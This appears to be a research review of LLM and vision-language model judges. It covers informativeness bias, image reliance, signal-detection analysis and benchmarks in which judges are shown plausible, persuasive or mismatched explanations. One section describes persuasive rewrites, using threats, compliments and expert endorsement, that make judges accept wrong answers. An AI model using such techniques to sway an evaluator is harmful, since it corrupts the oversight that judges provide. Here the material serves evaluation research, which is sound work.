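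*JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The researchers sampled several attempts at each question and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so always choosing the longer answer should give a judge almost no advantage.

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 56.6%. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, but a judge that guessed independently each time would score only 25%, because it judges each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o was also judging its own mistakes, which are likely to be especially hard for it to recognise.

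The test does not vary informativeness, and two answers of the same length can still differ in how much they claim. It is useful here as a control because it shows that judges can fail badly even when the wrong answer isn't longer. An error on one of Wu and Aji's pairs or on a hard RM-Bench case therefore need not come from a preference for detail. A judge's accuracy was also close to the same model's accuracy at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

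More reasoning before the verdict made judging much more accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, was right in 70.6% of pairs at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high. At high effort, it correctly judged all 42 coding pairs and 89.8% of the reasoning pairs, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, where a judge may not know the relevant fact. The stronger standard model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which gives a score without writing any reasoning, did better on the knowledge pairs, at 76.6%.

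## A preference for detail or a failure to check

A judge that picks a detailed wrong answer may be giving detail too much weight, or it may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, in which case detail may be the best clue it has. Either fault produces a high informativeness bias score, but the remedies differ. A better judging procedure can help a judge that fails to use what it sees, while a judge that can't detect the error probably has to be replaced with a more capable model.

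### Detail as a clue

Suppose a judge can't tell from the park photograph whether the bench has an inscription. If it must pick a winner, it has to rely on something other than the image. Picking the more informative answer is right in 68% of pairs on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which is better than chance. On this view, the preference for detail is a reasonable inference, and the real weakness is in checking answers against the image.

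Zou and colleagues argue that the judges can often check. When they asked the model the park question directly, it answered that the photograph doesn't show the name, but as a judge it chose the invented one. They give several more examples but don't count how often this happens. They also write that a judge without the image can rely only on informativeness, which is the most extreme form of the same inference.

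The inference is only as reliable as the 68% figure, which depends on the mix of pairs. A judge cannot determine what mix it has been given, and the same rule could be wrong for most pairs in a different mix.

### A model with two quantities

None of the studies separates the two faults with a formula, but the published accuracies allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a judge checks successfully in a share $k$ of pairs and picks the recorded answer in all of them. In the remaining pairs, it picks the more informative answer with probability $q$. Its accuracies on the two subsets are then

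$$\text{Acc}_{\text{IDS}} = k + (1-k)\,q$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{CDS}} = k + (1-k)(1-q)$$

Adding the two equations removes $q$, and subtracting them gives the bias score:

$$k = \text{Acc}_{\text{IDS}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{CDS}} - 1, \qquad \text{IB} = (1-k)(2q-1)$$

All quantities here are proportions, so an IB of 0.59 means 59 percentage points. For GPT-4o, $k$ is $0.853 + 0.263 - 1 \approx 0.12$. The second equation then gives $q \approx 0.83$.

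The table also shows what the model predicts for each judge's accuracy on the original mix of pairs if $q$ were different.

| Judge | $k$ | $q$ | IB | Accuracy if $q = 0.5$ | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.83 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.19 | 0.75 | 40.6 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.08 | 0.66 | 29.5 | 53.9 | 59.2 | 70.5 |

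Phi's IB is low because its choices in the unchecked pairs are closer to random, with a $q$ of 0.66 where a coin toss would give 0.5. A judge with a $k$ of 0.5 and a $q$ of 0.8 would have about the same IB, 30, but its accuracy on the original mix would be 80% instead of Phi's 59%.

The last column supports the objection, at least on this benchmark. A judge that can check only 12% of pairs gains about 11 points of accuracy by favoring detail as much as GPT-4o does, and would gain another 5 by always choosing the more informative answer. If the subsets were equal in size, favoring detail would not change accuracy, which would be $(1+k)/2$ for any $q$.

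### Where the model could fail

The model assumes that the judge checks equally often in both subsets, which may be false, since the image affects accuracy more on the correctness-driven pairs. If the share of pairs checked successfully differs between subsets, the two accuracies can't determine both shares and $q$, but they still set limits. If $q$ is the same in both subsets, GPT-4o checks successfully in at most 14% of the correctness-driven pairs and Gemini in at most 24%. The share could be much higher in the informativeness-driven pairs, up to 44% for GPT-4o.

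Checks can also go wrong, for instance when the judge misreads the image. If a judge checks a share $m$ of pairs and gets a share $a$ of those right, the formula for $k$ gives $m(2a-1)$. GPT-4o's accuracies would also fit a judge that checks 41% of pairs, gets 64% of those right and picks the more informative answer in the rest. A low $k$ can therefore result from unreliable checks as well as rare ones. Errors in the human labels also lower $k$. If 10% of the recorded preferences were wrong at random, a perfect judge would have a $k$ of about 0.73.

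A deeper problem is that the model assumes a judge either checks a pair or relies on detail. A judge might notice that the laptop in the cat photograph is black and still decide that several extra details outweigh one wrong colour. The model would count that pair as unchecked. So $k$ and $q$ summarise a judge's verdicts well enough, but we can't tell from them whether the judge missed the error or discounted it.

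### Errors that the judge can see

A more direct method is to test the judge's perception separately. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as an object's colour, number or position, while keeping the reasoning and fluency intact. The judge compared each correct answer with its altered version and also answered a direct question about the image. The researchers used its reply to that question to sort its errors into two kinds.

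| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Judge also failed the direct question | Judge answered the direct question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

More than half of the wrong verdicts came from judges that could answer the direct question. Inability to see therefore explains a large part of the errors, but less than half, at least for these two small models.

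The split probably exaggerates how far the judges ignored visual evidence. A direct question points to the disputed detail, but a judge comparing two long answers has to find that detail first. A judge able to check the colour may have failed to do so because it didn't identify the colour as a detail to check, rather than because it preferred the wrong answer.

The judges also made these errors when the altered answer was about as detailed, and so about as informative, as the correct one. When the researchers damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, the judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When the researchers changed only the visual detail, accuracy was more than 10 points lower. The judges rejected wrong answers more reliably when the text itself contained signs of a mistake.

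### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

In these comparisons, the judge chooses between two different answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the answer fixed and varies the explanation that comes with it. Its benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended thinking, so a capable model could answer all the rest.

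A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote 180 answers, of which 84 were correct and 96 incorrect. Each of 14 VLM judges saw one answer at a time with its image and question, but no reference answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings count as rejection.

The explanations were 80 to 100 words long. Some were plain justifications written after the answer. Others were chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer. A third group consisted of persuasive rewrites based on 41 techniques, including threats, compliments and expert endorsement. One question asked which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita. According to the plain justification for the answer "Ethiopia", Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it.

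The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last two rows are controls.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When a plausible explanation was attached, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect without an explanation. The drop was largest for the plain justifications of answers to hallucination-prone questions (20.9 points) and smallest for those about charts (8.2 points).

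Deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejection. The judges seem to have responded to an ordinary, relevant reason for the answer.

The judges also rejected right answers less often, by about 11 points, so the two changes nearly cancelled and overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Based on the average rates, a plain justification lowers accuracy when fewer than about 54% of the answers are right and raises it when more are. If 90% were right, accuracy would rise by about 8 points, even though the judges would still miss more of the wrong answers than they would without a justification.

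### Criterion and discriminability

Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to determine whether the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just became more lenient. The theory comes from the study of perception, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), for example, tests whether changing a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, acts like a change in leniency.

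Imagine that every answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression is above a cut-off. Right answers give higher impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_r$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

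$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about −1 for 16% and about +1 for 84%. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily.

Without explanations, the average rejection rates give a $d'$ of about 0.54 and a $c$ of about −0.46. With plain justifications, the distance between the groups ($d'$) hardly changes, at about 0.61, but the cut-off ($c$) moves a long way, to about −0.84.

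Cai and colleagues calculate the criterion and discriminability for each judge before averaging. The average criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications, 0.45 with chains of thought and 0.39 with persuasive rewrites, and the criterion fell for 12 of the 14 judges. Average discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. However, the 95% interval for plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, wide enough to allow a real change from the starting value of about half a standard deviation. The evidence that judges became more lenient is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their discrimination stayed the same.

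The same formulas apply to the informativeness bias results if choosing the more informative answer counts as acceptance. GPT-4o then has a $d'$ of 0.42 and a $c$ of −0.84, Gemini-2.5-Flash has 0.57 and −0.55, and Phi-4-multimodal has 0.21 and −0.38. Signal detection theory treats every verdict as a matter of degree, while the simpler model assumes all-or-nothing checks, but it ranks the three judges in the same order as $k$ and $q$ do.

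### Vacuous and mismatched explanations

Length and the look of an explanation can't account for the effect. The researchers attached a vacuous 76-word text that mentions "key visual elements" and "important contextual clues" but nothing specific to the question, and draws a conclusion "with moderate confidence". This text raised the criterion by 0.08, a small shift towards rejection.

The control is imperfect because human raters gave the vacuous text 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with about 4.7 for the plausible explanations. The vacuous text also expresses doubt, which may have made some judges less likely to favor it. Still, readability alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the mismatched explanations scored 4.1 for readability and had by far the strongest effect in the opposite direction.

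A mismatched explanation is a chain of thought taken from another question in the same field, such as an account of Tajikistan's disease burden attached to a question about a different chart. Adding one raised the criterion by 0.95 on average and made all 14 judges stricter. They rejected 54.0% of the right answers, compared with 23.3% when the same answers and images came without an explanation. By these rates, overall accuracy was about 61%, higher than without an explanation, because just over half of the answers were wrong, which favored stricter judging.

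The instructions asked only whether the final answer was correct, although an irrelevant explanation may otherwise be a fair reason to mark a response down. The judges apparently relied on how well the explanation fit the answer instead of checking the answer against the image. They still made some use of the image, since discriminability usually fell when the researchers replaced it with a blank one.

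### Two judges that resisted

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not shift their criterion towards acceptance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest judge when the explanations were plausible. It rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they had no explanation and 63.5–67.7% when they had one. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plausible or vacuous, so the content seems to have made little difference. It also reacted least to mismatched explanations.

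GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker at baseline, rejecting only 28.1% of the wrong answers. With plausible explanations, it rejected 34.4–39.3%, and its discriminability rose by 0.22 to 0.50. A vacuous text also raised discriminability, by 0.29, so the reasons themselves probably did not help Luna much. It may have judged more carefully whenever the prompt contained more text.

Luna's resistance did not carry over to a second set of 240 answers, about where objects are in everyday scenes. There it rejected 75.0% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 70.8% when they came with a plain justification. The drop is five answers, so it is weak evidence of a problem, but it suggests that the improvement on the main set was not general. The open-source judges lost an average of 20.3 points on the same set.

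All 14 judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting their developers offer, so the commercial models may do better with more reasoning. Cai and colleagues told six open-source judges to reason before giving a verdict. On the four-label scale, explanations still raised these judges' ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 without the reasoning step.

### Questions that the judges can answer

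Judges seem to rely on explanations even when they could check the answer themselves. JUPE has a separate set of 70 easy questions, each with a deliberately wrong answer. On their own, the judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one, and the rejection rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges.

The judges accepted 16% of wrong answers when no explanation was attached and 23% when one was. If they had accepted a wrong answer every time they could not answer the question themselves, and only then, they would have accepted only about 7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the clearest case. It answered every question correctly but accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with one.

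This is good evidence that judges rely on the text even when they have something better to go on. A model may answer a question correctly when asked and still not use that answer when judging. But the drop is only about half as large as on the main set, so being able to answer the question does seem to reduce the effect. Reasonable inference may account for part of the effect, and the rest looks like a failure to check.

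### Explanations for judges of text

Studies of text judges also suggest that the effect depends on how well the judge can check answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got 23.2% right. Ten judges assessed the answers with and without Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The table converts the published results for three of these judges into shares of the wrong and right answers.

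| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Qwen3-8B became far more lenient, as did most of the judges in JUPE. The two stronger models became stricter, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors. In these figures, however, the two models did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the formulas above, $d'$ fell from 1.49 to 1.40 for DeepSeek and from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude. Their agreement with the correct labels rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied good reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept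 wrong answers.

Detailed explanations can also make judges too strict when the judges have the evidence to catch any error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five LLM judges to audit restaurant recommendations using customer reviews. If a recommendation was wrong, the reviews always included one that exposed the error. The researchers also varied how much the judges were told about how the assistant had supposedly checked each recommendation, from nothing to a step-by-step record. The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, the judges also rejected more of the correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed, rising from 39% to 60%.

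In about 60% of those mistaken rejections, the judge cited the missing names. Adding the names removed that complaint, but three of the five judges still became stricter as the accounts got longer. Detail therefore does not make every judge more likely to accept. In this test the judge could find the error by reading a short review, whereas in JUPE it had to interpret an image.

### Prompt remedies

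Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the judging prompt on ten of their judges. The two that worked best were an instruction to be conservative about accepting the answer and an instruction to work out an answer independently before verifying the candidate. The table gives the average results when persuasive explanations were included.

| Prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
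|---|---|---|
| No explanation, standard prompt | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, standard prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation, own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |

The reported gains of 25% and 13% are relative. In percentage points, the conservative instruction recovered 6.0 of the 15.8 points lost because of the explanations, and answering first recovered 3.1. Most of the 6.0-point gain came from two small Gemma models, which each improved by more than 20 points. The other eight judges improved by an average of only 2 points, and two of them got slightly worse.

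Neither instruction changes discriminability much. Calculated from the average rates, $d'$ is about 0.52 with the standard prompt, 0.55 with the conservative instruction and 0.51 when the judge answers first. The instructions mainly move the cut-off part of the way back, so the judge rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. This may be useful to a developer who worries most about accepting wrong answers. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it or be persuasive raised rejection of wrong answers by less than one percentage point on average.

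### How an explanation differs from added informativeness

An explanation normally makes an answer more informative, but it also gives a reason to believe the answer. For example, saying that Volkswagen is a German manufacturer adds information about the car but no reason to believe it is a Volkswagen, whereas pointing out the logo adds both. JUPE has no condition that adds true, relevant background without supporting the answer, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from information alone.

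One of the 41 persuasion techniques, which packs the explanation with information, comes close to testing this. It lowered rejection of wrong answers by 14.4 points when the model writing the explanation could see the image, compared with an average of 12.7 points for all the techniques. The most effective techniques varied widely between judges, so the 1.7-point gap is weak evidence that denser information has an effect of its own. However, all these explanations were about the same length and already supported the answer, so extra facts may not have made them much more persuasive.

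In JUPE, the judge also evaluates a single answer, while informativeness bias concerns a choice between two. A more lenient criterion would have little effect on that choice if both answers had equally good explanations. If only the wrong answer had a good explanation, the leniency would make the judge more likely to choose it, and the result would look like informativeness bias.

Answers in the pairwise benchmarks usually mix the conclusion with the supporting detail. Cai and colleagues tested this format on six open-source judges by merging the answer and explanation into a single response. Explanations then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the answer and explanation were separate.

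## How far judges use the image

One way to test whether a VLM judge uses the image is to take the image away and see how much accuracy the judge loses. Zou and colleagues call this loss the image reliance score (IRS):

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

The question and the two answers stay the same. An IRS of 0 means the judge is right equally often with and without the image.

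### Accuracy without the image

The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent and its IRS in percentage points.

| Judge | IRS, MLLM-as-a-Judge | IRS, VL-RewardBench | Accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with → without image | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, with → without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 2.82 | 4.02 | 65.28 → 62.46 | 59.46 → 55.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 | 66.45 → 65.46 | 61.12 → 57.92 |
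| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 | 66.92 → 64.94 | 56.25 → 53.71 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 | 58.95 → 59.96 | 48.83 → 46.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 | 56.21 → 53.32 | 44.76 → 42.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 | 65.35 → 65.48 | 56.01 → 54.13 |

Without the image, no judge loses much more than 4 points, and two do slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges make almost no use of images.

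Chance could account for some of these differences. If the image changed whether the judge was right in a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the IRS would be about 0.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 points on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-OneVision's −0.13 would then not be a detectable difference. But a large benefit from the image would be very unlikely to go undetected by chance.

### Gains and losses that cancel

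A low IRS does not mean that the judge ignored the image. Let $g$ be the share of pairs in which adding the image turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and $l$ the share in which it turns a right verdict into a wrong one. Then

$$\text{IRS} = g - l$$

while the share of verdicts that change is $g + l$. GPT-4o was wrong in 34.54% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without the image and in 33.55% with it, so $g$ can be at most 34.54% and $l$ at most 33.55%. Its IRS of 0.99 is therefore compatible with the image changing anything from 1% to 68% of its verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, prove the general rule that the difference in accuracy cannot exceed the share of verdicts that change.

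A judge that changes many verdicts without becoming more accurate is still using the image. It may be misreading it, or finding small errors in answers that people preferred anyway.

The text alone is also often enough to pick the right answer. Always choosing the more informative answer is right in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. If the image supports that same answer, removing the image doesn't change the verdict, even for a judge that had checked it carefully.

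This explains only part of the result. Without the image, GPT-4o misjudged more than a third of the pairs, and adding the image reduced those errors by only about 3%. On VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored below chance from the text alone, so it had plenty of room to improve, but adding the image raised its score by only 2.13 points. The judges get little net benefit from the image, but we can't tell from the IRS how often they use it.

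### The link to informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues also report results that connect the IRS to informativeness bias (IB). The IRS is higher on correctness-driven pairs than on informativeness-driven pairs for every model on both benchmarks. When they remove the image, IB rises by up to 18.6 points.

These are really the same result. IB is the difference between the accuracies on the two subsets, and the IRS of each subset is the accuracy that it loses without the image, so

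$$\text{IB}_{\text{without}} - \text{IB}_{\text{with}} = \text{IRS}_{\text{CDS}} - \text{IRS}_{\text{IDS}}$$

If the image matters more on correctness-driven pairs, IB must rise when the image is removed. The second result therefore shows the size of the effect but isn't independent evidence for it.

The size of the gap shows how much an overall IRS can hide. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, where 32% of the pairs are correctness-driven, a gap of 18.6 points would put the IRS about 12.6 points above the overall figure on those pairs and about 6 points below it on the rest. Even the judge with the highest overall IRS on that benchmark, 2.89, would gain about 15 points on correctness-driven pairs and lose about 3 on the others. Such a judge would be using the image a good deal, mostly to reject detailed answers, and would sometimes reject them wrongly.

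Zou and colleagues write that the bias causes the judge to pay less attention to the image. Their experiment shows only an effect in the other direction, that access to the image reduces the bias. To test their claim, they would have to change how informative the answers are and see whether the judge then uses the image less. Comparing judges gives the claim little support. Among the five judges with both IB and IRS figures on MLLM-as-a-Judge, those with a higher IB tend to have a lower IRS, but the correlation is only about −0.4, which is weak evidence with so few judges.

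### Changing what the image shows

Khanbayov and Kurban criticise the comparison with and without an image for another reason: a judge may react to the absence of an image without having used the image's content. They therefore study tests that keep an image in the prompt but change what it shows.

Suppose a chart comes with a written chain of reasoning, and one step falsely claims that the tallest bar is blue. The researchers edit the chart so that the tallest bar is blue and leave the text alone. A judge that rejected the reasoning before should now accept it. Some judges change their verdicts after any alteration, so the researchers also re-encode the original image without changing its content and subtract the changes that this causes. The result is the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

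$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one whose verdict always follows the facts scores 1.

A low VGS may not mean that the judge is blind to the image, because its verdict can follow the edit only if it also reads the edited chart correctly. It might read the original chart well but miss the new colour, or see the new colour and still rely on its first expectation. Either failure lowers the score even though the judge used the original image, which is the kind it handles in practice.

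### Detecting an error in the unedited image

The remedy is a second test that needs no edited image. The judge scores two versions of the reasoning against the original image, one correct and one with the false visual claim. The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct version higher. The false claim is supposed to be as plausible as the true one from the text alone, so a judge that doesn't use the image should reach at most 0.5, and less if it often gives both versions the same score.

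Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, $\pi_2$ the same share for edited images, and $\Delta$ the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, GEDR equals $\pi_1$ and VGS equals $\pi_2 - \Delta$, so

$$\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2) + \Delta$$

On chart questions, GPT-4o has a GEDR of 0.58, a VGS of 0.27 and a $\Delta$ of 0.08. Of the 0.31 gap between GEDR and VGS, 0.23 comes from edits that the judge missed and 0.08 from unstable verdicts.

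One of the formula's assumptions is that a judge that misreads the original image does not misread it as showing the false value. This assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold there.

The table gives averages over the four datasets for all nine judges.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
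| VisualPRM-8B (trained to score reasoning steps) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The researchers noticed this pattern before deriving the theory for it, so they predicted it in writing for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running that judge. The prediction held on all four datasets.

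The averages give equal weight to datasets of very different sizes, which inflates some judges' scores. GPT-4o scores 0.95 on both measures on ScienceQA, which contributes only 22 questions, all about state capitals on a map. On the two larger datasets, with 100 and 104 items, its VGS is 0.27 and 0.38 and its GEDR is 0.58 and 0.63. With 100 items, a GEDR of 0.58 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so that result alone does not rule out that GPT-4o ignores the image.

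The most extreme result is for Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, which gave the correct reasoning the higher score in all 22 cases, for a GEDR of 1.00, but had a VGS of 0.00. A developer who had only the VGS would discard a judge that was reading every map. Llama's average score did fall when the map was edited, from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10. The VGS was still zero mainly because individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. The case is good evidence that a VGS can mislead, though for a more mundane reason than the one emphasised in the theory.

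A GEDR of 0.65 is also not very high. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it couldn't tell the two versions apart, it would have recognised the error in only 30% of cases. Because the two versions are about equally informative, the test shows that a judge can use the image when neither version offers more detail, but not whether it still does so when the wrong answer is more detailed.

### Missing images and wrong images

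Khanbayov and Kurban also replaced the image with a blank one or with an image from another item. The four general-purpose commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong one. For the four general-purpose open-weight judges (those whose trained parameters are public), the figures were 24% and 41%. A judge can therefore react strongly to a blank image because it detects a missing image more readily than a mismatched one.

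GPT-4o changed 46% of its verdicts on charts when the image was blank, although its accuracy in Zou and colleagues' comparisons hardly depended on the image. The tasks differ in that a judge evaluating one piece of reasoning can reject it for lack of evidence, whereas a judge comparing two answers must choose one even if it has only the text to go on.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran similar tests on 26 judges, with 1,804 samples drawn from 29 benchmarks. The judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, first with the proper question and image and then with one of them replaced. If $y$ is the first score and $\hat{y}$ the second, their measure of sensitivity, called Bias-Deviation, is the average of

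$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

over all samples with a first score above 1. A drop from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5, and a drop to the minimum score counts as 1. Higher is better in the tests below, because the judge should mark the answer down.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
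| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 |
| Average over all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

The last two columns are the clearest to compare, since in both the answer does not fit its context. Nearly all the judges penalized answers that did not match the question, a mismatch they could detect from the text. When the answer did not match the image, the average penalty was about half as large. GPT-5.1 removed 30% of the available points from answers that described a different picture. General ability does not explain this, because o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models and scored far below Gemini-3-Pro.

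The black-image results are harder to interpret because an answer may still be right when the judge can't see the picture, and it is unclear what score that answer should get. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on three judges, giving them the option to decline. The judges declined in 6.5% to 26.1% of all samples, and the overall scores changed little. But the researchers excluded the declined samples from the scores, even though declining is a sensible response to a black image. Qwen3-VL-8B's average on the tests with missing input fell from 0.377 to 0.176, probably because this excluded many of the samples it had handled well. Judges allowed to decline are therefore probably somewhat better than these scores suggest.

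### Small visual errors

A judge that detects an unrelated image may still miss a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate answer. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* with four models from early 2026, each at its highest reasoning setting: Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

The researchers chose 600 prompts from seven existing benchmarks for the part of the benchmark on answers about images. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote a good answer to each prompt, then wrote altered versions with a specific fault, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador or adding a statue to a park that has none. Human annotators checked every altered answer and separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases.

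When the judges scored one answer at a time, they gave the faulty answer the same score as the original in 25% to 48% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. When they saw both answers together, they failed to choose the original in 12% to 23% of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest failure rate in pairwise comparisons under every prompt.

Pairwise comparison probably helps because the two answers are nearly identical, so the judge can see from the difference which detail to check. In an ordinary benchmark pair, the answers differ almost everywhere. The judge then has to find the doubtful detail itself, and its failure rate may be closer to its rate on single answers.

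The results for harmless changes raise doubts about the pairwise figures. The judges should have rated the original and the changed answer as equally good, but they did so in only 12% to 23% of cases. Khan and colleagues count a pairwise comparison as a failure unless the judge chooses the original alone. If they applied the same measure to harmless changes, Gemini-3.1-Pro with its best prompt chose the original in 88% of pairs with a real error and 87% of pairs without one. Some of its success would then come from preferring the original's wording or completeness, and it could have noticed far fewer than 88% of the visual errors.

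More reasoning did not reliably help. It improved the scoring of single answers about images but generally made pairwise comparison worse.

### Judges that contradict their own answers

Zou and colleagues argue that a judge can recognise the right answer and still choose the wrong one because it is more informative. This is a stronger claim than saying that judges overlook errors. Besides the park bench example, they give three in which the same model answers the question directly and then contradicts that answer as a judge.

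- Asked what is written at the top of the left page of the open book, GPT-4o correctly gave the heading about the Orthodox Catholic Church. As a judge, it placed the same heading on the right page.
- Llama-3.2-Vision-90B had to write a question with the answer "cigarette" for the photograph of the motorcyclist. It asked what the rider is holding in their mouth. As a judge, it objected that nothing in the image clearly shows the cigarette in the rider's mouth.
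- Phi-4-multimodal described the cat as lying on a black laptop. As a judge, it criticised an answer for not mentioning the laptop's silver colour.

(In the second example, the printed verdict is for the correct answer, but the judge's explanation and the researchers' caption both favour the other one, so the printed verdict is probably a mistake.)

The contradictions are real, but they don't quite fit the claim that the judges give informativeness more weight than correctness. If they did, we would expect an explanation like "Answer B has the colour wrong but is much more detailed". None of the three explanations mentions an error in the preferred answer. Instead, each judge accepts a false statement about the image or doubts a true one, as if it had taken its description of the image from the answer. A written explanation is not a reliable record of how a model reached its verdict, but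 these three suggest that the judges didn't use their own reading of the image to compare the answers.

Three or four selected examples also can't show how common this is. To find out, Zou and colleagues could have directly asked each judge the question from every correctness-driven pair and compared the judge's answer with its verdict.

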